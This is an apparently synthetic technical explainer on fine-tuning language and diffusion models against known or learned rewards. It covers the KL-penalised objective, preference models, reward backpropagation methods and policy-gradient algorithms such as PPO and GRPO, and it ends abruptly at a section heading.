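# Fine-tuning generative models with known rewards and with rewards learned from offline or online feedback

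## The four feedback settings and the objective they share

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new text, images, molecules or other objects resembling the examples it learned from. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first pre-train a base model on a large body of data, after which its outputs look realistic but vary widely in quality. They then fine-tune it, adjusting its parameters so that it produces more of what somebody wants, such as summaries that readers prefer or proteins that hold their shape. A reward function gives each output a numerical score for how well it meets that goal. Fine-tuning against this score draws on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect reward.

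The choice of algorithm depends largely on whether a program can compute the reward, and on whether new labels are still available once training has begun. A program can score a piece of code by running tests as often as needed, and the score is as accurate as the tests. No program can compute how much a reader will like a summary, so the developer has to collect labels (ratings, measurements or choices between outputs) and use them to train a reward model that predicts the reward of unlabelled outputs. Labels usually cost far more than running a program, and the reward model's predictions can be wrong.

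### Generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) starts from this product and treats the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks the next action in a given situation.

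A diffusion model generates an output by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of T steps. At step t, the network takes the current noisy object xₜ and computes the mean of a normal distribution, from which the sampler draws the slightly cleaner xₜ₋₁. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) maps this process directly onto RL: the situation is xₜ, the action is the choice of xₜ₋₁, and the reward is zero until the last step, when the finished output x₀ receives r(x₀). Because the next situation is the action just taken, the policy doesn't have to learn how its environment responds to its actions, as a walking robot would.

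The same holds for text, where the next situation is the old text plus one token. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this to justify treating an entire response as one action. This shortens the mathematics, but the step-by-step view is needed again when an algorithm has to decide which token or denoising step to change.

### The objective and its solution

Maximising reward alone tends to give bad results even when the reward is sensible as far as it goes. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by declining to answer anything. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model. Write p for the policy's distribution over outputs and base for the base model's. The objective is then to choose p to maximise

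E[r(x)] − α KL(p‖base), with x drawn from p.

KL(p‖base) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/base(x)) over outputs x drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as p puts more weight on outputs that the base model rarely produces. The positive number α, which many papers write as β or η, sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. With prompts, the objective applies to each prompt separately. For language models, the base model is usually a pre-trained model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

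Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to hold the policy in the region where a learned reward is still valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, since labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution. Define

q(x) = base(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z,

where Z is the sum of base(x) exp(r(x)/α) over all outputs, so that q adds up to one. Putting the definition of KL into the objective gives −α times the average of log p(x) − log base(x) − r(x)/α. The last two terms together equal −log q(x) − log Z. The whole objective is therefore

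α log Z − α KL(p‖q).

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, reaching zero only when the two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality). So the best policy is q, and its value is α log Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this solution the same way and builds a training method on it.

A toy case makes the formula concrete. Suppose the base model has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and α is 0.25.

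| Output | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/α) | Base × exp(r/α) | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.52 |

The fifth column sums to Z ≈ 5.28, and dividing it by Z gives the sixth. Average reward rises from 0.175 to 0.69. The KL divergence is about 1.11, so the penalty is 0.28 and the objective is 0.42. A policy that always produced C would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.75, for an objective of 0.25, not much better than the base model's 0.175. The solution depends heavily on α. At α = 1 the probabilities are roughly 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, while at α = 0.1 C has a probability of 97%.

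Only the ratio r/α enters the solution, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because the constant also appears in Z and cancels. The KL-penalised optimum can make rare outputs common, but an output with probability zero under the base model keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives another interpretation of the formula, in which the base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/α) acts as the evidence, and q is the posterior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies this interpretation to rewards learned from people and to rewards that a program can verify. The derivation doesn't depend on how r was obtained, so the same objective can be used with every kind of feedback.

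Because q is known in closed form, no training is needed for A, B and C. One can use rejection sampling, which draws from the base model and keeps each draw with probability exp((r − 1)/α). This keeps every C, about 14% of Bs and 2% of As, and the surviving draws follow q exactly. About one draw in ten survives. With real outputs, there are far too many possibilities to sum for Z, and the good ones may be so rare that almost nothing survives. Uehara and colleagues' main objection to rejection sampling is that it becomes very inefficient unless the base model already produces high-reward outputs fairly often. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters so that it produces such outputs directly.

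It remains to connect the formula for whole outputs with the step-by-step policy. For text, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual bookkeeping. The reward goes to the last token, and every token pays α times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the base model. Logs of a product add up, so the token charges sum to the charge for the whole response. In a diffusion model the per-step charges sum to a KL divergence between whole denoising paths, which is stricter, since many paths can lead to the same image. Uehara and colleagues nonetheless show that the final outputs follow q. The version of the proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which deals with whole trajectories of steps, helps to see why. The best distribution over paths multiplies each path's base probability by exp(r/α) and renormalises. The reward depends only on where a path ends, so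 all the paths to a given x₀ get the same factor, and adding them up gives base(x₀) exp(r(x₀)/α)/Z. (The result assumes that training may adjust the distribution of the starting noise along with the denoising steps.)

At each step, the best policy weights every option by the exponential of its soft value divided by α. The soft value of a partial output is α times the log of the average of exp(r/α) over the ways the base model might finish it. Suppose a first token decides between A and "not A", with base probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, and a second token then decides between B and C. The soft value of "not A" is about 0.68, which is higher than its average reward of 0.58 because the exponential gives extra weight to the chance of reaching C. Weighting the first token by soft value gives probabilities of 0.13 for A and 0.87 for "not A", and weighting the second by the rewards gives 0.40 for B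 and 0.60 for C. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.13 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.52 for C. In practice, nobody can compute soft values exactly for long texts or images, and fine-tuning algorithms differ partly in whether they estimate them or do without them.

### What the developer can find out about the reward

Uehara and colleagues classify fine-tuning problems by the access each problem gives to the reward r. They had diffusion models in mind, but the classification works equally well for text models.

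| Setting | What training can obtain | Typical case | Dominant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, differentiable | A score and its gradient, for any output | A neural network that scores images | Compute and memory |
| Known, black-box | A score only, for any output | A physics simulator; tests for code | Compute and memory |
| Unknown, offline labels | A fixed set of labels | Past experiments; stored comparisons | Labels, and errors where they are sparse |
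| Unknown, online labels | New labels on request, within a budget | A laboratory that tests each new batch | Labels |

A gradient shows how a small change in the output would change the score. When one is available, Uehara and colleagues recommend reward backpropagation, which passes the gradient back through the denoising steps, because it is computationally efficient. When memory is the tighter limit, they suggest PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which needs only scores and raises the probability of high-scoring outputs in small, limited steps. PPO is also one of their recommendations for the black-box case. Training a differentiable imitation of the black box and using its gradient does not always work. They give an example from chemistry, where simple networks predict molecular properties accurately from "fingerprints", hand-designed summaries of a molecule's structure. The step from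 molecule to fingerprint has no gradient, and an imitation that avoided fingerprints would lose the features that make the prediction accurate.

When the reward is unknown, feedback efficiency (how much true reward is gained per label) also matters. Ziegler and colleagues measured this in a controlled experiment that treated a known reward as unknown. A classifier of positive and negative reviews supplied the true reward, and a simulated labeller always chose the continuation that the classifier scored higher. RL against a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did nearly as well as RL with direct access to the classifier. This is encouraging, but a labeller that never contradicts the true reward is easier to learn from than a person.

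Offline labels create a further difficulty, as the toy case shows. Suppose a developer labels 20 outputs of the base model and then stops. On average one of them is C, and there is a 36% chance that none is, yet the solution gives C more than half of the probability. Coverage, the degree to which the labelled data represent what the fine-tuned policy will produce, is therefore poor for the outputs where the reward model's accuracy matters most. If the reward model overrates an output that is rare in the labelled data, the policy will produce that output often, and the predicted reward will climb while the true reward stalls or falls (overoptimisation). Uehara and colleagues recommend pessimism here, which means lowering the predicted reward where the data give little support.

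Online labels ease this problem because the developer can label what the policy now produces. Twenty outputs drawn from the solution would include about ten Cs. The laboratory scheme that Uehara and colleagues describe repeatedly labels outputs of the current model, refits the reward model on all the data collected, and fine-tunes against the refitted reward model with a bonus for unexplored regions. The labels train only the reward model, which can then score any number of further outputs without new measurements. A method that used each measurement directly in a policy update would need a new measurement for every output it learned from. However, collecting labels on demand is expensive, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) calls the online setting the costlier one for this reason.

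### Ratings, choices and the Bradley–Terry model

A rating is a number assigned to a single output. It may be an instrument's measurement of a protein's stability or a person's score of seven out of ten for an image. Fitting a reward model to ratings is ordinary regression. But people are not very good at giving absolute scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons each time a labeller reads a prompt.

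To get from choices back to a reward, most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that a labeller prefers output x to output y is

P(x beats y) = 1/(1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))).

When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of beating the other. In the toy case, C beats A with probability 0.73, and C beats B and B beats A with probability 0.62 each. A developer trains the reward model by adjusting its parameters to maximise the total log-probability of the choices the labellers made.

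Each choice carries little information. If someone compared only A and B repeatedly, it would take about sixty choices to distinguish B's win rate from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real labellers are also noisy. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The model also assumes that a single number per output explains every choice. Song and colleagues point out that this rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

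Choices can identify rewards only up to a constant, since adding the same number to every reward leaves each probability unchanged. InstructGPT removed this ambiguity by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which doesn't change the KL-penalised solution either. The scale of the rewards does affect the probabilities, and rewards of 0, 5 and 10 for A, B and C would make C beat A practically every time. The amount of disagreement among labellers therefore determines the scale, and α has to be chosen to suit it.

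Together, the two formulas imply that fine-tuning amplifies preferences. Labellers favour C over A by odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the solution multiplies the base model's odds of C against A by that figure raised to the power 1/α. Here 1/α is 4, so the odds increase by a factor of about 55. Fine-tuning amplifies the reward model's mistakes in the same way. If the reward model overrates C by 0.25, C's weight is multiplied by a further 2.7.

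### Two meanings of "online"

InstructGPT's training is the standard example of learning from human choices with RL, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. They then ran PPO on another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. For each prompt, the current policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and PPO updated the policy using that score and a per-token KL penalty. The policy therefore learned from its own new outputs throughout, while the reward model stayed fixed.

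Papers disagree on whether PPO against a reward model trained on a fixed dataset is online. Song and colleagues call it online because it keeps sampling from the current policy. They contrast it with offline methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the stored comparisons. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the word in the same sense. Xiong and colleagues call the same procedure "offline PPO" because it collects no human feedback after the first stage. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise bases the distinction on whether new preference data can be collected. A 2024 survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and settles the question for its own purposes by counting the reward model's score as feedback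 from the environment.

On-policy samples are outputs drawn from the current policy, whoever or whatever scores them. Online feedback means new labels from the true source, requested during fine-tuning on the current policy's outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "on-policy" for preference data collected on the trained model's own outputs, which in these terms is online feedback. A method can easily use on-policy samples without online feedback. The objective itself needs no new labels, but it does need on-policy samples, as Song and colleagues note, because KL(p‖base) is an average over outputs of p, and estimating it directly means drawing from p.

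Training can also require far more samples from the policy than human labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the policy trained on two million of its own outputs, while 5,000 human comparisons, all collected beforehand on the base model's text, were enough for good results. Collecting comparisons during training instead made no clear difference on those tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time. Both policies in the Reddit comparison trained on their own samples and differed only in whether labels were collected during training, so calling both "online" would obscure that difference.

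InstructGPT falls between offline and online feedback. Its team could repeat the cycle by labelling outputs of the latest policy and refitting the reward model. Most of its comparisons came from supervised models, but some came from PPO-trained policies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, explicitly distinguishes its methods by when they collect labels. The offline version collects every choice on responses from the initial policy, fits a reward model once, and then trains the policy against that fixed model. The periodic version collects new labels after every 400 batches of 64 choices and retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points. The online version updates both after each batch. All three versions train the policy on its own samples.

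## Known rewards that can be differentiated

Many rewards for images are themselves neural networks. The LAION aesthetic predictor, for example, predicts how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. It captures human taste imperfectly, but during fine-tuning it is treated as a known reward. The software that trains neural networks can also differentiate a network's output with respect to its input, so the developer gets both the score and its gradient, which has one entry for every colour value of every pixel.

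A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values. To find out by trial which to raise and which to lower, one would have to evaluate the reward once for the original image and once more for each altered value. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, gets the whole gradient from one evaluation and one backward pass through the reward network, which together take only as much compute as a few evaluations. Without the gradient, the training algorithm gets one number per image, the reward, and has to compare many images to work out which features raised it.

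Differentiating through the reward makes training much faster. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, and maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, a policy-gradient method that uses only scores. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared its method's speed with DDPO's on the same four graphics processors, using a reward network trained on human choices between images. Its method reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The gain extended beyond the score, as people preferred its images to DDPO's 82% of the time for quality and 64% of the time for matching the prompt.

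### Sending the gradient back through the denoising steps

Each iteration of reward backpropagation starts with a prompt and random noise x_T, which the policy denoises in T steps to an image x₀. The reward network scores x₀ and provides the gradient of the score with respect to x₀. Backpropagation carries this gradient through the denoising steps, from last to first, and computes at each step how the policy's parameters θ affected the score. The optimiser adds up these contributions and moves θ a small distance in the direction that raises the reward. The next iteration uses new noise.

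The gradient can pass through the random sampling steps because the sampler draws its noise from a fixed distribution and adds it to the network's mean. For any given noise, x_{t−1} is therefore a smooth function of xₜ and θ. Many samplers add no noise after the starting x_T.

By the chain rule, step t contributes

∂r/∂x₀ · J₁ · J₂ ⋯ J_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂θ,

where J_s is the Jacobian of step s, the matrix of derivatives of x_{s−1} with respect to x_s. The last denoising step (t = 1) has no Jacobians in its contribution, while the first of 50 steps has 49. Suppose the image were a single number and each step magnified small changes by a factor of 1.1. The earliest step's contribution would then grow about 107-fold on its way back, and with a factor of 0.9 it would shrink to about 0.6% of its size. Clark and colleagues did find that gradients explode as they pass through more steps. Clipping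 them to a small maximum length helped, but did not close the gap with shorter chains.

### Fitting the chain into memory

Backpropagation needs the values that each layer computed in the forward pass. A chain of T denoising steps runs the network T times, so memory grows in proportion to T. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues, ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB for one image at a time, and backpropagating through a 50-step chain would take about 1 TB.

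They reduced the memory in two ways. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze each weight matrix W and add to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and training changes only B and A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, that means 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Adapters reduced the trainable parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and halved the memory to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing keeps only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. It further reduced the memory to 15 GB, which fits on one graphics processor. The gradient is the same, but each training step takes about twice as much computation.

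Truncation saves computation as well as memory. Clark and colleagues call their full method DRaFT. Its truncated form, DRaFT-K, backpropagates through only the last K steps and treats the image entering those steps as a constant. With K = 1, checkpointing is unnecessary. The truncated gradient is biased because it leaves out how earlier steps affected the result.

In the terms of *Reward Score Matching* (2026), DRaFT-K gives up consistency to save memory, and the loss can be large. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient from the last step alone is nearly at right angles to the gradient from more than 30 steps, yet they got better results with shorter chains. The table lists their scores beside those of Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose method, AlignProp, draws K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Both groups used version 2 of the Human Preference Score (HPSv2), the reward network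 trained on human choices, but they scaled it differently.

| Steps that carry the gradient | Clark and colleagues | Prabhudesai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.270 | 2.74 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 | 2.91 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 | – |
| Last 10 | 0.343 | 3.14 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 | – |
| All 50 | 0.303 | Collapsed within two epochs |
| Random, 0 to 50 | – | 3.30 |

Both groups got poor results with the full chain, but their results differ for very short chains. If the scales differ by a factor of ten, as the base models' scores suggest, Clark and colleagues' one-step version beat every version of AlignProp. AlignProp's low one-step score may therefore reflect its training set-up more than a limit of one-step gradients. Clark and colleagues tested only fixed values of K, so their results don't show how a random K would have done in their set-up.

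Training on only the last step changes more than fine detail because the same network, with the same weights, performs every step. When Clark and colleagues switched the trained adapters on for only part of the sampling process, they had to leave them on for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially. Their DRaFT-LV method reduces the variance of the one-step gradient by adding fresh noise to the finished image, denoising it again and summing the resulting gradients. Two such repeats roughly doubled training efficiency for about 10% more computation.

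### Collapse, and the KL-penalised alternative

These methods maximise the reward alone, which amounts to setting α to zero in the KL-penalised objective. In the toy case with outputs A, B and C, the best policy would then always produce C. Clark and colleagues saw much the same when they maximised the aesthetic score. Images improved at first, then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor didn't prevent this. A bonus for dissimilar images increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score.

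They got the best results by shrinking the adapters after training, which moves the policy back towards the base model. They judged this by how well gains on HPSv2 carried over to PickScore, another network trained on human choices. A KL penalty did worse, but they computed it only at the last denoising step, so the result is weak evidence about the full objective.

In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) aim to reach the KL-penalised solution itself. They prove that penalising the policy for deviating from the base model at each denoising step generally leads to the wrong distribution, because training can't change the distribution of the starting noise. Suppose that 70% of starting noises always lead the base model to A, while the other 30% lead to B or C. Training can shift probability from B to C, but the probability of A stays at 70%. With α = 0.25, the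 policy ends up giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.12 and 0.18, whereas the KL-penalised solution gives them 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52.

Earlier work corrected this bias by training a second model to choose the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead change how much noise the sampler adds during fine-tuning. Their "memoryless" schedule adds so much noise in the early steps that the finished image doesn't depend on the starting noise, then gradually reduces the added noise to zero. Any starting noise can then lead to any output, which removes the bias. After fine-tuning, the model can go back to a sampler that adds no noise.

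Adjoint matching then trains the policy by regression. It is easiest to describe for flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the sample should move towards a finished image. The algorithm samples with the current policy and computes the reward gradient at the finished image. It carries this gradient back step by step through the base model, which gives a vector g at each step (the "adjoint", up to sign). It then trains the policy's velocity towards

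v_policy = v_base + (σ²/2α) g,

where σ is the amount of noise at that step. Since the algorithm treats the samples and g as constants, it can process each step separately and never needs the whole chain in memory.

In this formula, the reward's gradient determines how far the policy should depart from the base model, and once the policy has moved that far, no further correction is needed. Plain reward backpropagation, by contrast, keeps changing the model as long as the reward has a nonzero gradient. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report better realism and prompt-matching than existing methods, with diversity retained, though how much diversity remains depends on α.

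Carrying the gradient back through the base model simplifies the exact calculation, which has extra terms that depend on how the policy has changed. These terms average to zero at the solution, so dropping them saves computation without changing the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) stresses that, because of this, g is not generally the true gradient along the path, and derives a version of the loss for other noise schedules.

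### Separating coverage from chain length

Increasing K in DRaFT gives more steps a training signal and passes that signal through more Jacobians. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects. Its framework, FlowBP, first generates an image without recording gradients and stores every intermediate image and velocity. It then recomputes a few of the velocities with gradients switched on and adds up all the steps again. The sum reproduces the finished image exactly, but only the recomputed steps use backward-pass memory.

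FlowBP-Sparse, the simplest variant, treats the input to each recomputed step as a constant, so the gradient is a sum over the chosen steps, with no product of Jacobians that could explode. FlowBP-Bridge passes an adjustable fraction of the gradient from the later part of the chain to the earlier part through a single Jacobian. FlowBP-Lagrange covers the chain in two long steps and uses a polynomial approximation to make them more accurate.

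The team compared these with four earlier methods on three image models. They trained each for 250 or 300 iterations with HPSv2.1 as the reward and tested on 400 held-out prompts. Among the earlier methods, ReFL stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump and scores that prediction. DRTune differentiates several separate steps, and LeapAlign makes two long leaps. The table gives results for FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters. ImageReward is another network trained on human preferences, and GenEval checks whether the image contains the requested objects, colours, counts and positions.

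| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | ImageReward | GenEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | 1.01 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | 0.393 | 1.39 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.390 | 1.39 | 68.3 |
| DRTune | 0.392 | 1.43 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign | 0.406 | 1.44 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.408 | 1.47 | 68.2 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.412 | 1.52 | 68.8 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.413 | 1.49 | 69.9 |

The new variants lead on most measures, but on HPSv2.1 and ImageReward the differences between methods are far smaller than the gain each method makes over the base model. The choice of method matters more on GenEval, where ReFL gains less than 3 points over the base model and FlowBP-Lagrange gains nearly 7. No variant was best on all three models. The preference and quality scores all come from trained networks, and none of them measures diversity, so the comparison can't show whether the higher scores came with more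 collapse.

The experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. ReFL and DRTune score a predicted image, which is an average over the possible finished images and doesn't look like a natural picture. When Wang and colleagues made both methods score the finished image instead, all five preference and quality measures improved, with HPSv2.1 rising from 0.393 to 0.399 for ReFL and from 0.392 to 0.400 for DRTune. In FlowBP-Bridge, passing an intermediate fraction of the gradient across the bridge worked best. Earlier steps seem to carry useful information about the reward, and long products of Jacobians seem to have spoiled it.

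### When the gradient is affordable

Another way to shorten the chain is to start from a model that needs fewer steps. Developers can train ("distil") a model to do in one to four network calls what the original model does in dozens. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) adapted several fine-tuning methods to such models and compared them using the same code for sampling, scoring and evaluation. They tested seven implementations on a distilled version of the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and also fine-tuned a distilled video model with 1.3 billion parameters.

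Methods that use the reward gradient were the most effective when the reward was differentiable and its gradient was practical to compute. ReFL alone was a strong baseline. For other rewards, Lin and colleagues favour methods that compare the scores of several outputs for the same prompt, especially those modelled on DiffusionNFT, which generally reached high rewards in relatively few iterations.

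Compute and memory limits are hardest to meet for video, because the policy has to generate many frames for each score and a backward pass through the reward has to cover them too. Lin and colleagues note that sampling already takes most of the time and memory in many-step training, and an even larger share for long videos.

Their example of a reward without a usable gradient is the accuracy of text in an image, measured by optical character recognition (OCR). The score depends on which characters the software recognises, so it changes in jumps. Sometimes a reward lacks a gradient only because of how its software is written. The usual programs for JPEG compression give no gradient, but Clark and colleagues rewrote the algorithm in a differentiable form and trained a model to produce images that compress well.

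### Why sampled text blocks the gradient

In text generation, the sampling step isn't differentiable, even when the reward model is. A language model computes its token probabilities smoothly, but the sampler then picks one token. Raising the probability of token C from 0.050 to 0.051 leaves most draws unchanged and switches a few of them to C. If the sampler's random number is held fixed, the derivative of the chosen token with respect to the probabilities is therefore zero, except at the switching point, where it doesn't exist. As a result, the reward model's gradient can't be backpropagated through the sampled tokens to the policy.

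A relaxation replaces the choice of one token with a weighted blend of tokens. Exact sampling can be done by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picking the token with the largest total. Gumbel-softmax, the best-known relaxation, instead gives each token a weight proportional to exp(total/τ), where τ is a temperature. Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. Exact sampling picks A. At τ = 1 the blend is 0.56 A, 0.40 B and 0.04 C, and the reward can be differentiated with respect to all three probabilities. At τ = 0.1 the blend is 0.96 A and 0.04 B, which is close to a real choice, but the gradient is tiny for most draws and very large for the few in which the largest totals are nearly tied.

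The blend gives an approximate, biased gradient, because real text never mixes 56% of one word with 40% of another, and a reward model trained on real text may score such an input unreliably. A straight-through estimator avoids scoring blends by using the chosen token in the forward pass and the blend's derivative in the backward pass, but this mismatch still biases the gradient.

Relaxations are easier to use for DNA, which has four letters, or proteins, which have twenty common amino acids, when the reward network takes a table of letters by position and accepts fractional entries. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice affects all the later ones, so the chain to differentiate is as long as the response. The reward model must also use the same vocabulary and accept blends of tokens. For these reasons, developers usually fine-tune language models with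 methods that need only the reward score.

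## Known rewards that return only a score

Docking programs, which estimate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, usually return a score but no gradient. The same is true of unit tests for code and the object detectors behind GenEval. Fine-tuning against such rewards instead uses the derivative of the policy's own probabilities. The policy network computes those probabilities, so their derivative is available no matter how the reward is computed.

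### The policy gradient

Write p(x) for the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to output x. The average reward is the sum of p(x)r(x) over all outputs. Only p depends on θ, and the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, so

∇ E[r(x)] = Σ r(x) ∇p(x) = E[r(x) ∇log p(x)].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling a batch, scoring each output and averaging. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it can be discontinuous or computed by a program that nobody can inspect. The 1992 algorithm REINFORCE uses this estimate directly.

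Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log p zero. The difference r(x) − b is called the advantage. If all rewards lay between 100 and 101, plain REINFORCE would raise the probability of every output it drew, good or bad, and only a very large batch would cancel the errors. With b near the average reward, REINFORCE lowers the probability of below-average outputs.

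In the earlier toy case, the base model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. If training adjusts one number per output and a softmax turns the three numbers into probabilities, the expected gradient for each number is p(x)(r(x) − 0.175), where 0.175 is the average reward. This is −0.12 for A, +0.08 for B and +0.04 for C. C has the highest reward, but B's gradient is twice as large because the base model produces B five times as often. Policy gradients therefore first strengthen good outputs that the policy already produces, and an output that doesn't appear in a batch contributes nothing to that batch's gradient.

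An output's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so every token or denoising step receives the same multiplier. Developers include the KL penalty either in the reward or as a separate term in the loss.

### Clipping and groups

Generating outputs is slow, so it pays to make several updates with each batch. After the first update, however, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a step's probability under the current policy and its probability when the sampler drew it. For each step, it maximises

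min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. Let ε be 0.2, and suppose that a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30. The objective grows until the probability reaches 0.36 and is flat beyond that, so this sample stops pushing. For a negative advantage, it is flat below 0.24. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If updates for other samples have lowered a good token's probability to 0.20, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pulls it back up. Clipping only removes an incentive, and updates for other samples can carry a probability past the limit.

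*Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two older models. The sampling policy defines the ratio and is refreshed at every iteration, while the KL penalty is measured against a separate reference model.

PPO for language models usually takes its baseline from a value network, which predicts the final reward from a partial output. This network is often as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without one. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes

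Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the policy answers a maths problem eight times and gets two answers right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero. The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, even where the reasoning is sound.

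If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group takes as much compute to generate as any other but gives no reward signal. This happens to about 10% of groups of eight at a success rate of 25%, 66% at a success rate of 5%, and 92% at 1%. Larger groups help: at a success rate of 5%, only 29% of groups of 24 have equal scores. Partial credit also helps, because it distinguishes between answers that a pass-or-fail reward would score the same.

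Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effective value of α, because the optimum depends only on r/α. Dividing the rewards by 0.433 has the same effect as cutting α to 43% of its nominal value for that prompt. At a success rate of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so α in effect falls to a tenth of its nominal value. GRPO therefore constrains the policy to stay near the base model less strongly on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. With continuous scores, the division can also inflate trivial differences. Eight images whose scores differ only in the third decimal place still get advantages of magnitude around one.

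LOOP (leave-one-out PPO) still compares outputs within a group but skips the division. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) presents it as a way to combine PPO's better use of samples with the lower computing requirements of REINFORCE, which doesn't have to keep several networks loaded at once as PPO does. Each output's baseline is the average reward of the others in its group. In the example above, a right answer is compared with seven others, of which one is right, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. A wrong answer gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. These advantages are the differences from the group mean multiplied by 8/7, so they still depend on the size of the reward.

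### Imitating high-scoring samples

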